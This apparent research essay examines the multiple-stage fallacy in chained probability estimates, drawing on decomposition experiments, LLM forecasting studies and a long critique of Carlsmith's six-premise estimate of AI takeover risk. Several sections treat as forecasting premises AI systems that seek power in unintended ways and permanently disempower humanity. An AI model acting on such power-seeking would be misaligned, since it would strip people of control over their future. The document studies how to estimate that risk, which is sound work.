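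In the LessWrong discussion of the 2012 estimates, Yudkowsky called the list a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He said he could make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures into one or two categories and splitting up the ways to succeed. Another commenter calculated that if every step were capped at 99%, the combined probability of a hundred steps could be at most 37%, but Kaufman's 24 steps could still reach 79%.

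The list did leave out some routes. It covered only revival as a computer simulation, and a commenter asked about reviving the body itself. Kaufman thought the chemicals that protect frozen cells were too toxic for that, and later put the probability of this route at under 0.1%. His estimate for the main route was only 0.07%, so a second route with a probability of 0.05% would have raised the total by about 70%. His decision would have been the same, since the total would still have been far below 3%.

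Nobody yet knows whose estimate was best. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* reports that 436 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, without listing the steps, gave cryonics a 5.8% chance, down from around 30% in 2021. The median among the six friends on the bus was about 8%. Six people are too few to support a general conclusion, but their median was no lower than the Metaculus estimate.

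### Experiments on quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested whether splitting a problem improves accuracy by giving 151 students up to five questions with known answers. Some students directly estimated, for example, how many Americans had dropped out of high school in 1969. Others estimated the population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of students who were in high school, and the percentage of high school students who dropped out, and the researchers multiplied these estimates. This is much like a chain of conditional probabilities, except that it starts with a population.

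The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an answer twice or half the true value was off by a factor of 2. They compared direct and split estimates 13 times, using different groups of students, and the split estimates were significantly better in nine comparisons and worse in one. In one group, the typical direct estimate of American tobacco production was off by a factor of 103, and the typical split estimate by a factor of 2.1. Splitting generally helped most on the questions that students knew least about.

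MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), however, found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting a question into steps can make estimates less accurate. They recruited 280 people and used ten questions, seven of which appear here.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Typical error, direct | Typical error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9× | 47× |
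| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34× | 1.7× |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8× | 11× |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20× | 16× |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93× | 1.9× |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46× | 6.9× |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong attributed this to people having little feel for very large numbers. As an example, they cited a question in the 1975 paper about how many postcards Philadelphia students sent to a radio contest. A misprint turned 66.5 million into 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

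Splitting helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. If one part is 20% too high and another is too low by the same factor, the errors cancel, but if both are 20% too high, the answer is 44% too high. Neither condition held for the question about Argentine immigrants, because people were as unsure about the parts as about the total, and their errors were not independent.

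Even where splitting helped, it mostly did so by preventing very large errors. Across all ten questions, 9% of the split estimates came within 10% of the true value, compared with 11% of the direct ones. People who split the problem were slightly less overconfident, but only because they had less confidence in their answers.

MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have similar trouble with very small numbers, such as the chance of dying from botulism in a given year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. If so, multiplying steps should help most when the true probability is tiny. This is little help in judging a disputed chain, because people are usually arguing about whether the probability is tiny. Errors on near-certain steps are also less likely to cancel than errors on quantities, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

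### Experiments on probabilities

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how random error in the parts affects the final probability. A simple example uses one related event, rain. Suppose the commuter thinks she gets home by six on 40% of rainy evenings and 60% of dry ones, and that it rains on half of all evenings. Her overall probability of getting home by six is then the equally weighted average of the two figures, 50%.

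Each of her three figures might typically be off by 10 points, in a random direction. An error in either conditional figure shifts her answer by half as much, because each has a weight of one half. An error in the chance of rain shifts it by a fifth as much, because rain makes a difference of only 20 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so her answer is typically off by √(5² + 5² + 2²), or about 7 points. If her direct estimate would have been off by 10, splitting the forecast has made it more accurate.

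The benefit disappears if optimism leads her to set both conditional figures too high, because the two halves of the error then add up to 10 points again. Splitting also makes her estimate less accurate if the related event almost decides the outcome. If she gets home on time on 5% of rainy evenings and 95% of dry ones, nearly all of any error in her estimate of the chance of rain carries into the answer, and the typical error grows to 11 points.

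Multiplying the steps in a chain does not average out their errors in this way. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%. If each estimate is typically off by 5 points and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 7 points. If all six estimates are 5 points too low, for example because a cautious forecaster lowered each one, the product falls to 38%. If all six are 5 points too high, it rises to 74%.

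Two experiments tested the weighting method. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by judging the answer's probability under different outcomes of a related event. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports that the second method gave more accurate answers, and that students' answers varied less when they repeated the questionnaire. It attributes the improvement to smaller random errors and less extreme probabilities.

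These results are encouraging for conditional questions, but they don't carry over to chains. A weighted average tempers overconfidence because it always lies between the conditional figures that go into it, whereas a product of probabilities is never higher than its lowest factor. The student marble experiment described earlier is closer to a chain, and its product was too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones.

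### How forecasters use smaller questions

Superforecasters are known for splitting hard questions. The "superforecasting" prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tells a language model to break "seemingly intractable problems into tractable sub-problems". A forecaster can follow this advice without multiplying probabilities. She may split a question to find out what she needs to look up, and then estimate the overall probability directly.

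Others split a question to get earlier evidence about it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends an approach from Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, in which analysts write clusters of short-term questions whose answers indicate which of several long-term futures is coming. Short-term questions help because forecasts are less accurate for events further in the future.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed this idea in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Between May 2022 and October 2023, it worked with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters on the question of whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The experts proposed nearer-term events that would change their answer, and the Metaculus series based on the study (2024) covers the four most informative. For each event, forecasters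 estimate the probability of that population collapse twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't.

A forecaster can use these pairs to check her own estimates. If she gives an indicator a 20% chance, and puts the ultimate risk at 5% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't, the overall risk is 1.4%. If she has been saying 5%, she has to revise at least one of her estimates. The pairs also help people locate disagreements. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's breakdown of a question, putting in one's own probabilities and calculating the result, much as Kaufman's companions did on the bus.

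The outcome can happen without any particular indicator, so forecasting with indicators doesn't mean multiplying the probabilities of a long list of conditions. The indicators could start to show within years which forecasters understood AI best, but the question they are meant to inform stays open until 2100.

### Language models that split questions

Language models make it easy to compare forecasting methods, because researchers can give the same model the same question with different instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. A positive change in the Brier score means the forecasts got worse.

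| Instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the question | 45.3% | – |
| Split by time period | 43.7% | −0.008 |
| Split into events | 46.0% | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from parts) | 45.6% | +0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 |

Only the harm from the Bayesian prompt was statistically significant. The average forecast for the split versions hardly changed, though it should have fallen noticeably if splitting always pushed forecasts down. But this is a weak test of the multiple-stage fallacy because many of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, have no natural chain of steps.

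In a second study, which added two reasoning models, the same team tested a prompt written by superforecasters. The model had to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the event if each were true, and then settle on a final answer. The prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, possibly because the model didn't have to estimate how likely the statements were, or the odds of the event if they were false, and so lacked the figures needed to weight its answers.

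More elaborate procedures have done better. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had models start with a base probability from a quantitative model, such as a model of share-price movements. The models then listed developments that the base probability left out and gave each one a multiplier for the odds. Before multiplying, they had to merge or drop developments that shared an underlying cause.

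On 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026, this procedure beat free-form searching and reasoning with the same model. GPT-5.4's Brier score improved from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Both improved scores were also better than those of the market prices. Some of the gain probably came from the quantitative starting point, but adding the separate factors improved the scores in every setting. A factor can raise or lower the odds, so adding more factors doesn't automatically push the forecast towards zero, as adding more steps to a chain can.

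Combining parts can also make a forecast too high. *CHAIN* (2026) describes a system that combined 39 causal chains and got a probability of 99.999%. Its rule treats the chains as independent routes to the event, any one of which is enough, so 39 chains with a probability of only 26% each would produce that figure. The system then blended the result with the language model's own estimate of 60% and forecast 84%. The event happened, but one outcome isn't enough to tell whether 84% was a better forecast than 60%.

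Developers now give forecasting models fairly cautious instructions about breaking a forecast into steps. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tells a model to start from a base rate and then consider the few smaller questions that would most change its estimate. *AlphaBet* (2026) requires models to always use code to calculate chained conditional probabilities, and to use only numbers found through research, because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess".

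### What a test of long chains would need

No study appears to have scored long chains of required steps against actual outcomes. The closest is *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). It asked eight language models, in separate queries, for the probability of one event, of a second given the first, of a third given both, and of all three together. By the chain rule, the product of the first three answers should equal the fourth.

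OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 30% of the sets built from forecasting-site questions and 54% of those built from news articles. A failure means an inconsistency at least as serious as giving two rival candidates, one of whom must win, chances of 50% and 60%. Models that did better on the check also tended to forecast better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.78, but a more capable model would probably do better at both.

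Making a model consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. One repair that Paleka and colleagues tried on GPT-4o mini reconciled the model's direct forecast with the weighted average of two conditional forecasts, a method close to the one that had helped the business students. They did not try a repair based on chains. Their scores measure the size of each inconsistency but not its direction, so they can't be used to tell whether the products were lower than the direct estimates. Many of the underlying questions have since resolved, so researchers could check whether the products or the direct estimates were closer to the truth.

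To test longer chains, researchers would have to choose the questions before anyone knew the answers, and include outcomes that seemed likely as well as unlikely. Otherwise they would repeat the selection problem in Silver's case, which people remember because Trump won. They could then randomly assign forecasters to estimate each outcome directly, in three steps, or in ten. If the ten-step group gave lower probabilities for the same outcomes, the researchers could check whether those estimates were more or less accurate. By recording what happened at every step, they could also see how often an outcome came about by a route the list had left out.

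The conditional probabilities of late steps would be the hardest to test. If six steps each have a 50% chance given the earlier ones, only 1 chain in 32 reaches the sixth. A thousand chains would provide about 31 tests of the last step, where poor conditioning should cause the largest errors. Language models could produce thousands of chains quickly, and could answer each version of a question, direct or split, without remembering the other. But people might not make the same mistakes as the models.

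The choice of score matters too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the Brier score gives little credit for skill with rare events. In its example, half the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% events perfectly but can't improve on 50% for the others scores worse than one who has no insight into the 5% events but is moderately good at the others.

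The average Brier score would hide the error that critics of chains complain about. Suppose that outcomes of a certain kind happen 4% of the time, and a chain of steps gives them a probability of 0.4%. That tenfold error worsens the average Brier score only from 0.038 to 0.040. The logarithmic score gets about a third worse, because it heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that happens. Even with the logarithmic score, the test would need many cases, since a hundred such forecasts would include only about four outcomes that happened.

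## Is the six-premise estimate of AI takeover risk too low because of its form?

Nobody has checked estimates from long chains of steps against outcomes, but many people have put their own numbers into the six-premise argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

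| By 2070: | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, act on plans, and understand how power would help those plans | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
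| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave only the new total, so the critics have mostly argued about the original numbers.

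Four of the six probabilities lie between 40% and 65%, as a critic of multiplying stages would expect, but Carlsmith gave reasons for each. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power, but a system only has to avoid doing so in the situations it meets, and developers can control some of those. Unsure how these considerations balanced, he gave the third premise 40%. For the fourth, he wrote that assuming the second and third premises raised the probability "a lot", because people would then be building dangerous systems that they were tempted to use. He stopped at 65% because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. He gave the fifth 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control.

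### Carlsmith's own caveats

Carlsmith cited Yudkowsky's post and Kaufman's reply to it, and warned that his own method could have all three faults Yudkowsky listed: conditioning poorly, being reluctant to give very high probabilities, and neglecting alternatives.

He accepted that he had left out some routes to catastrophe and called his estimates lower bounds. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases, which brings the total to 6% or 7%.

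He also warned that a short argument can hide how much has to be true for its conclusion to hold. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI, once built, has a 50% chance of taking over. If a takeover requires three things to happen, and on reflection she would give each a 60% chance if the earlier ones happen, her estimates multiply to about 22%. In an online discussion of the report, Carlsmith said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* could be read as a chain of steps, from the arrival of superintelligence through a fast take-off to a decisive advantage for one system. Bostrom attached no probabilities to the steps, so readers have to guess how likely he thought the final outcome was.

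To check whether the number of premises affected his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three. He gave 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to the safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing a catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6%. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so this estimate should be at least as high as the original 5%. The small shortfall is probably due to rounding. More importantly, Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises, so their agreement is not independent support for 5%.

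His most worrying caveat is that he tried to allow for two general doubts "hazily" in the probabilities. He felt that detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it. If he allowed for these doubts by lowering the probability of every premise a little, he counted them six times. Adding five percentage points back to each probability raises the overall estimate from 5.1% to 8.4%.

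He also did not claim much precision. His total was about 1% when he used low values for all the premises and about 40% when he used high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Soares's objection

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought this figure "much too low". One of his worries was that the numbers were mostly a product of the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% on each step, which gives about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

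The position of the 5% is weak evidence for this, because any estimate from 2% to 12% would also have fallen between the two figures. And if middling numbers had determined Carlsmith's answers, his three-premise version should have come out several times higher than his six-premise version, but it didn't. Soares could reply that middling numbers did determine the six-premise estimate, and that Carlsmith then carried that result over into the shorter version to keep the two consistent. Carlsmith's account of how he wrote the appendix is compatible with that.

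Soares also put his own numbers into both versions. With three premises he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had predicted that the longer list would lower his answer, and took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to allow fully for the fallacy.

About half of the drop comes from Soares answering the same question differently in the two versions. He gave 95% to the difficulty of building safe systems in the short version and 90% in the long one, which takes the total from 77% to 73%. He was certain that there would be strong incentives to build the systems, so assuming that premise should not have changed his answer. The rest of the drop comes from splitting his final 95% into two steps of 95% each, which is the effect he was looking for. He described the numbers as off the cuff and rounded them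 to the nearest 5%, so a gap this size doesn't show much.

Soares's 69% is more useful as evidence about the form, because he used the same six premises as Carlsmith and got an answer 13 times as high. He recognised that a gap of this size meant they disagreed about AI, and spent most of his comments on that disagreement. For example, he thought that few AI systems could do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, the fifth premise should get far more than 40% once the fourth is true. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of raising it for this reason. Doubling it to 80% would by itself bring his total to 10%.

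### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith thought long lists of premises were sometimes appropriate, because some predictions require many separate things to happen. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A forecaster should split that prediction into its parts and multiply their probabilities. He thought the skill lay in splitting an argument into as many separate claims as it really contains, and no more. He thought his own argument needed at least three: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

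Soares had argued that if the first one or two steps on a list come true, some underlying force is probably behind all of them, so the later steps should become very likely. Carlsmith agreed, and said that a good argument would make that force a premise. If Trump's chances depend on whether he is a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should estimate how likely that is. Suppose she gives it 10%, and thinks Trump would have an 80% chance of the nomination if it were true and 1% if it weren't. Her total estimate is then 8.9%. She has to include the 1% case because, as Carlsmith noted, Trump might win without being an effective campaigner.

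The underlying force is harder to identify in the AI argument. Carlsmith suggested three candidates: a sudden jump in AI abilities, general incompetence among governments and companies, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff". But he saw no reason for the technical difficulty of making AI safe to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. Those premises might be linked only because one person's worldview predicts all of them, as in the earlier example of the forecaster and her rival. Even then, confirming Carlsmith's first two premises would do little to support that worldview, since many people who dismiss the risk also expect powerful AI. Most of the updating should therefore happen after the third and fourth premises are confirmed.

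The two also disagreed about the versions of the argument that Carlsmith had phrased in terms of survival. In these, any one of several things is enough to prevent catastrophe, so giving each of six premises a probability of one half makes the chance of survival 63 in 64. Soares said this was the same calculation inverted, and wanted to see a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful, but said he had used the positive wording to address a different problem, which was that some readers think it virtuous to give any claim a low probability.

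### Lifland and the number of developers

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, thought its framing lowered people's estimates in another way. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it will go wrong. Lifland wanted forecasters to ask instead how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody will release a system that disempowers humanity, much as players of a strategy board game often think about which positions would put them within reach of a win.

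The difference matters if there are many developers. Suppose there are 20, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system. Someone who pictures a typical developer will think of 10%, but if the developers' failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a system is 88%. Developers who use the same methods will tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers that chance, and if they always do so it is only 10%. So Lifland's point is strongest if developers differ widely in their methods or their caution. Carlsmith did expect them to differ in caution, and counted this as a reason for concern under the fourth premise.

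Carlsmith replied that a forecast of winning positions would have to cover too much, including people misusing safe AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which no one releases a dangerous system. Lifland's own numbers for the six premises came to 30%, and he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route at 35% to 40%.

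### What superforecasters made of the premises

The closest thing to a test of Carlsmith's chain came from Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, gave the company a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave their final numbers in May 2023.

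| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Soares | Lifland | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
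| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** | **30%** | **0.2%** |

Estimates based on the same six premises differ by a factor of more than 300, so the six-premise form can't be the main reason Carlsmith got 5%.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and their low answer did not come from a row of cautious 50%s either. Combining their numbers for those three premises with his for the last three gives 10%, while the opposite combination gives 0.1%. The whole disagreement is about what happens after people have strong reasons to build systems that are hard to make safe, and most of it comes from their 5% for humanity losing power.

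Poor conditioning would cause errors in just those later steps. To judge the fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine that AI systems seeking power have already done over $1 trillion of damage, despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. Someone who keeps picturing the governments and companies of 2023 will find the next step far-fetched. But she might also imagine the disaster vividly and conclude that it would frighten people into stopping the systems. Either could explain the 5%. Part of the gap is about ethics rather than forecasting, since Carlsmith regarded the last premise as largely an ethical question. If his 95% replaced the superforecasters' 40%, the product of their estimates would be 0.5%.

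Good Judgment also asked for the overall probability that all six premises were true. The median answer was 1%, about five times the product of the median estimates for each premise. The gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also arise without any forecaster making a mistake, because the product of a group's median estimates can differ from the median of its members' individual products.

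| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **20%** | **18%** |

Each of them has multiplied correctly. Their median probability that both steps happen is 18%, but multiplying the medians for the separate steps gives 4%. The product is lower because A and B doubt different steps, and the medians for the steps include both doubts. With other numbers, the product of the medians can be too high.

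Detecting the fallacy requires comparing each forecaster's product with the same forecaster's direct estimate. Good Judgment's survey included a description of the multiple-stage fallacy, followed by a question about whether the forecasters' product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Their answers are in their individual reviews, but Carlsmith doesn't tally them in his summary of the exercise.

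Three people in the dispute gave both a product and a broader estimate. Carlsmith went from 5% to 6% or 7%, Lifland from 30% to between 35% and 40%, and Soares from 69% to 77%, though Soares said his real figure was higher still. The broader estimates were a tenth to two-fifths higher than the products. Some of the increase is for routes outside the six premises, and all three people had their products in mind or knew about the fallacy, which may have kept the gaps small. But these estimates don't suggest that the form alone turned a large risk into a small one.

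In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. That is six times their 1% for Carlsmith's scenario by 2070, but the 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, covers another 130 years, and includes catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's premises. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the 6% implies an unconditional chance of at least 2.4% by 2200. A forecaster could consistently hold that view and still give Carlsmith's scenario 1%.

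Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far towards the superforecasters' because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions that take decades to resolve. But people with good forecasting records tend to give lower numbers than his even after studying the arguments, and he did treat that as evidence for a lower estimate.

### Estimates that use no steps

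Most superforecasters who have estimated the risk directly have not given the much higher numbers we would expect if multiplying premises were what made it look small. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. The experts' medians were 3% and 12%. Carlsmith was asking about the loss of human control, which is a different event from either, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but 1% for his scenario is clearly close to the superforecasters' direct estimates. One participant has since disputed that most of the superforecasters engaged with the arguments in any depth.

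Direct estimates also vary as widely as products do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk discussed it together. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

The institute asked again between May and June 2026, this time defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' median probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Liam Robins's 2026 calculation used a superforecaster median of 0.88% by 2050 for an event of that size.

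The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also covered smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the experts gave 62%. So superforecasters think AI will probably do serious harm, but that the harm is very unlikely to grow into a catastrophe. They had shown the same pattern with Carlsmith's premises, though most of the smaller events they had in mind were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure that didn't involve an AI seeking power.

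AI models now give higher figures than the experts. The institute's ensemble of four leading models put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. These models are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts, which make up almost all of a chain like Carlsmith's, among the abilities they have not yet demonstrated.

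### What has changed since 2021

The median expert in the institute's survey put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 5% if it progressed rapidly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. If superforecasters still expect AI to develop too slowly, their estimates of the risk are probably too low, whether or not they multiply steps.

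Carlsmith's first two premises look much more likely to be true than when he wrote. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, and AI outperforms most specialists at some kinds of research. Treating both premises as certain and keeping his other numbers gives a takeover risk of 9.9%.

Some criticism of the second premise has been unfair. One online critic mocked Carlsmith for a "Multiple Stage Fallacy" estimate that gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. A defender correctly replied that the 80% was for *strong incentives* to build systems with all three of the abilities in the first premise. Carlsmith held back the other 20% mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work instead. That now looks too cautious, but Carlsmith had a reason specific to AI and wasn't just lowering the number by reflex.

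Carlsmith published another version of the argument in 2025 with essentially the same six premises. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He restates the premises without the conditions, which would be a mistake if he multiplied them, but he doesn't. He objects to an assumption behind two of the premises, not to how many there are. The assumption is that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad grants that power is useful. Money would be useful to him too, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, the assumption has to be that many AI systems would pursue power even if that meant a permanent catastrophe for humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument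 for that.

Since this assumption supports both the third premise and the fourth, it is a shared factor of the kind that Carlsmith said should become a premise. Suppose the strong assumption has a 40% chance of being true. Suppose also that the third premise has a probability of 70% if the assumption is true and 20% if it is false, and that the fourth premise, once the third has come true, has 80% and 30%. The third premise then gets 40% overall, as in Carlsmith's report. If it comes true, the probability of the assumption rises from 40% to 70%, and the fourth premise gets 65%, also as in his report. A forecaster who forgot to update the probability of the assumption would have given the fourth premise only 50%. Carlsmith's middling numbers are therefore compatible with careful conditioning, though they don't prove that he did it.

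Writing out the assumption lets readers see how much the total depends on it. With these numbers, Carlsmith's total falls from 5.1% to 1.2% if Thorstad is right that the assumption is false, and rises to 11% if it is true.

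## Can listing steps also make a conclusion look too likely?

By underestimating her chance of being home by six, the commuter overestimated her chance of being late. Multiplying her three figures gave a 39% chance of being home by six, which implied a 61% chance of being late. Allowing for the link between the bus and the road lowers the chance of being late to 47%, and the fast train lowers it to 28%.

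She could have reached the 61% without thinking about getting home on time at all. She will be late, it seems, if the meeting overruns, or the bus is late, or the road is jammed. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 minus the chance that none does, and "none of them happens" is a chain like any other:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B | not A) × P(not C | neither A nor B)

When any one of several events is enough to produce an outcome, moderate probabilities push the estimate up. If there are six independent events, each with a 50% chance, the outcome has a 63 in 64 chance, or 98%. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can then make the estimate too high. Six independent dangers that each deserve 2% have an 11% chance of producing at least one disaster, but a forecaster who won't go below 10% for any of them gets 47%.

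So the choice of which side to write as a chain greatly affects the answer. Silver listed what Trump needed to win the nomination. With the same evidence about Trump, a supporter could have listed what it would take to stop him: his voters had to desert him, the party had to settle on one rival, and that rival had to collect more delegates. At 50% for each step, Trump would have had a 12.5% chance of being stopped and an 87.5% chance of the nomination, compared with Silver's 1.6%.

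People rarely do this calculation explicitly. They call the case for something "disjunctive" and let readers assume that having so many routes makes it nearly certain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the word to the claim that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people, because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If there were five such advantages, each with an independent 40% chance, the chance of at least one would be 92%. If all five depended on the same breakthrough, it would be only 40%.

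### Soares's conditions for survival

Soares wanted Carlsmith to write survival as a chain of steps too, and gave an example in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Suppose humanity can survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers.

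Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether survival requires all three conditions, which is far from certain. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and survives 40% of the time when they don't, its overall chance of survival is 53.5%. The conditions could also be related. If the chance of a competent research culture is 80% with 20 years of preparation and 40% without, its overall chance is still 60%, but the chance that all three conditions hold rises from 22.5% to 30%.

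Soares also used this form for his own forecast in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that avoiding ruin requires a strategy for deploying AGI that prevents global destruction, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that work well enough internally to deploy AGI safely. Someone who knew nothing about these requirements and gave each 50% would get an 87.5% chance of ruin, close to Soares's figure. This doesn't show that Soares reached his figure by hedging, just as the position of Carlsmith's 5% didn't show that Carlsmith did, but a reader who is suspicious of one figure has the same reason to be suspicious of the other.

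### A hundred years at 99%

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms gave a deliberately bad argument for doom. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. A forecaster who gets to 2093 knows nothing about that year in particular, but 99% feels like a reasonable chance of surviving it. If he gives every year 99%, he calculates a 37% chance that humanity lasts the century and a 63% chance of disaster.

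The answer depends on his choice of a year as the unit. If he had felt 99% sure of each decade instead, the risk over the century would have been 10%. If he had felt 99% sure of each month, humanity's chance of surviving the century would have been about 6 in a million. To get a 5% risk over the century, he would have to be about 99.95% sure of each year, and nobody can tell that apart from 99% by feel.

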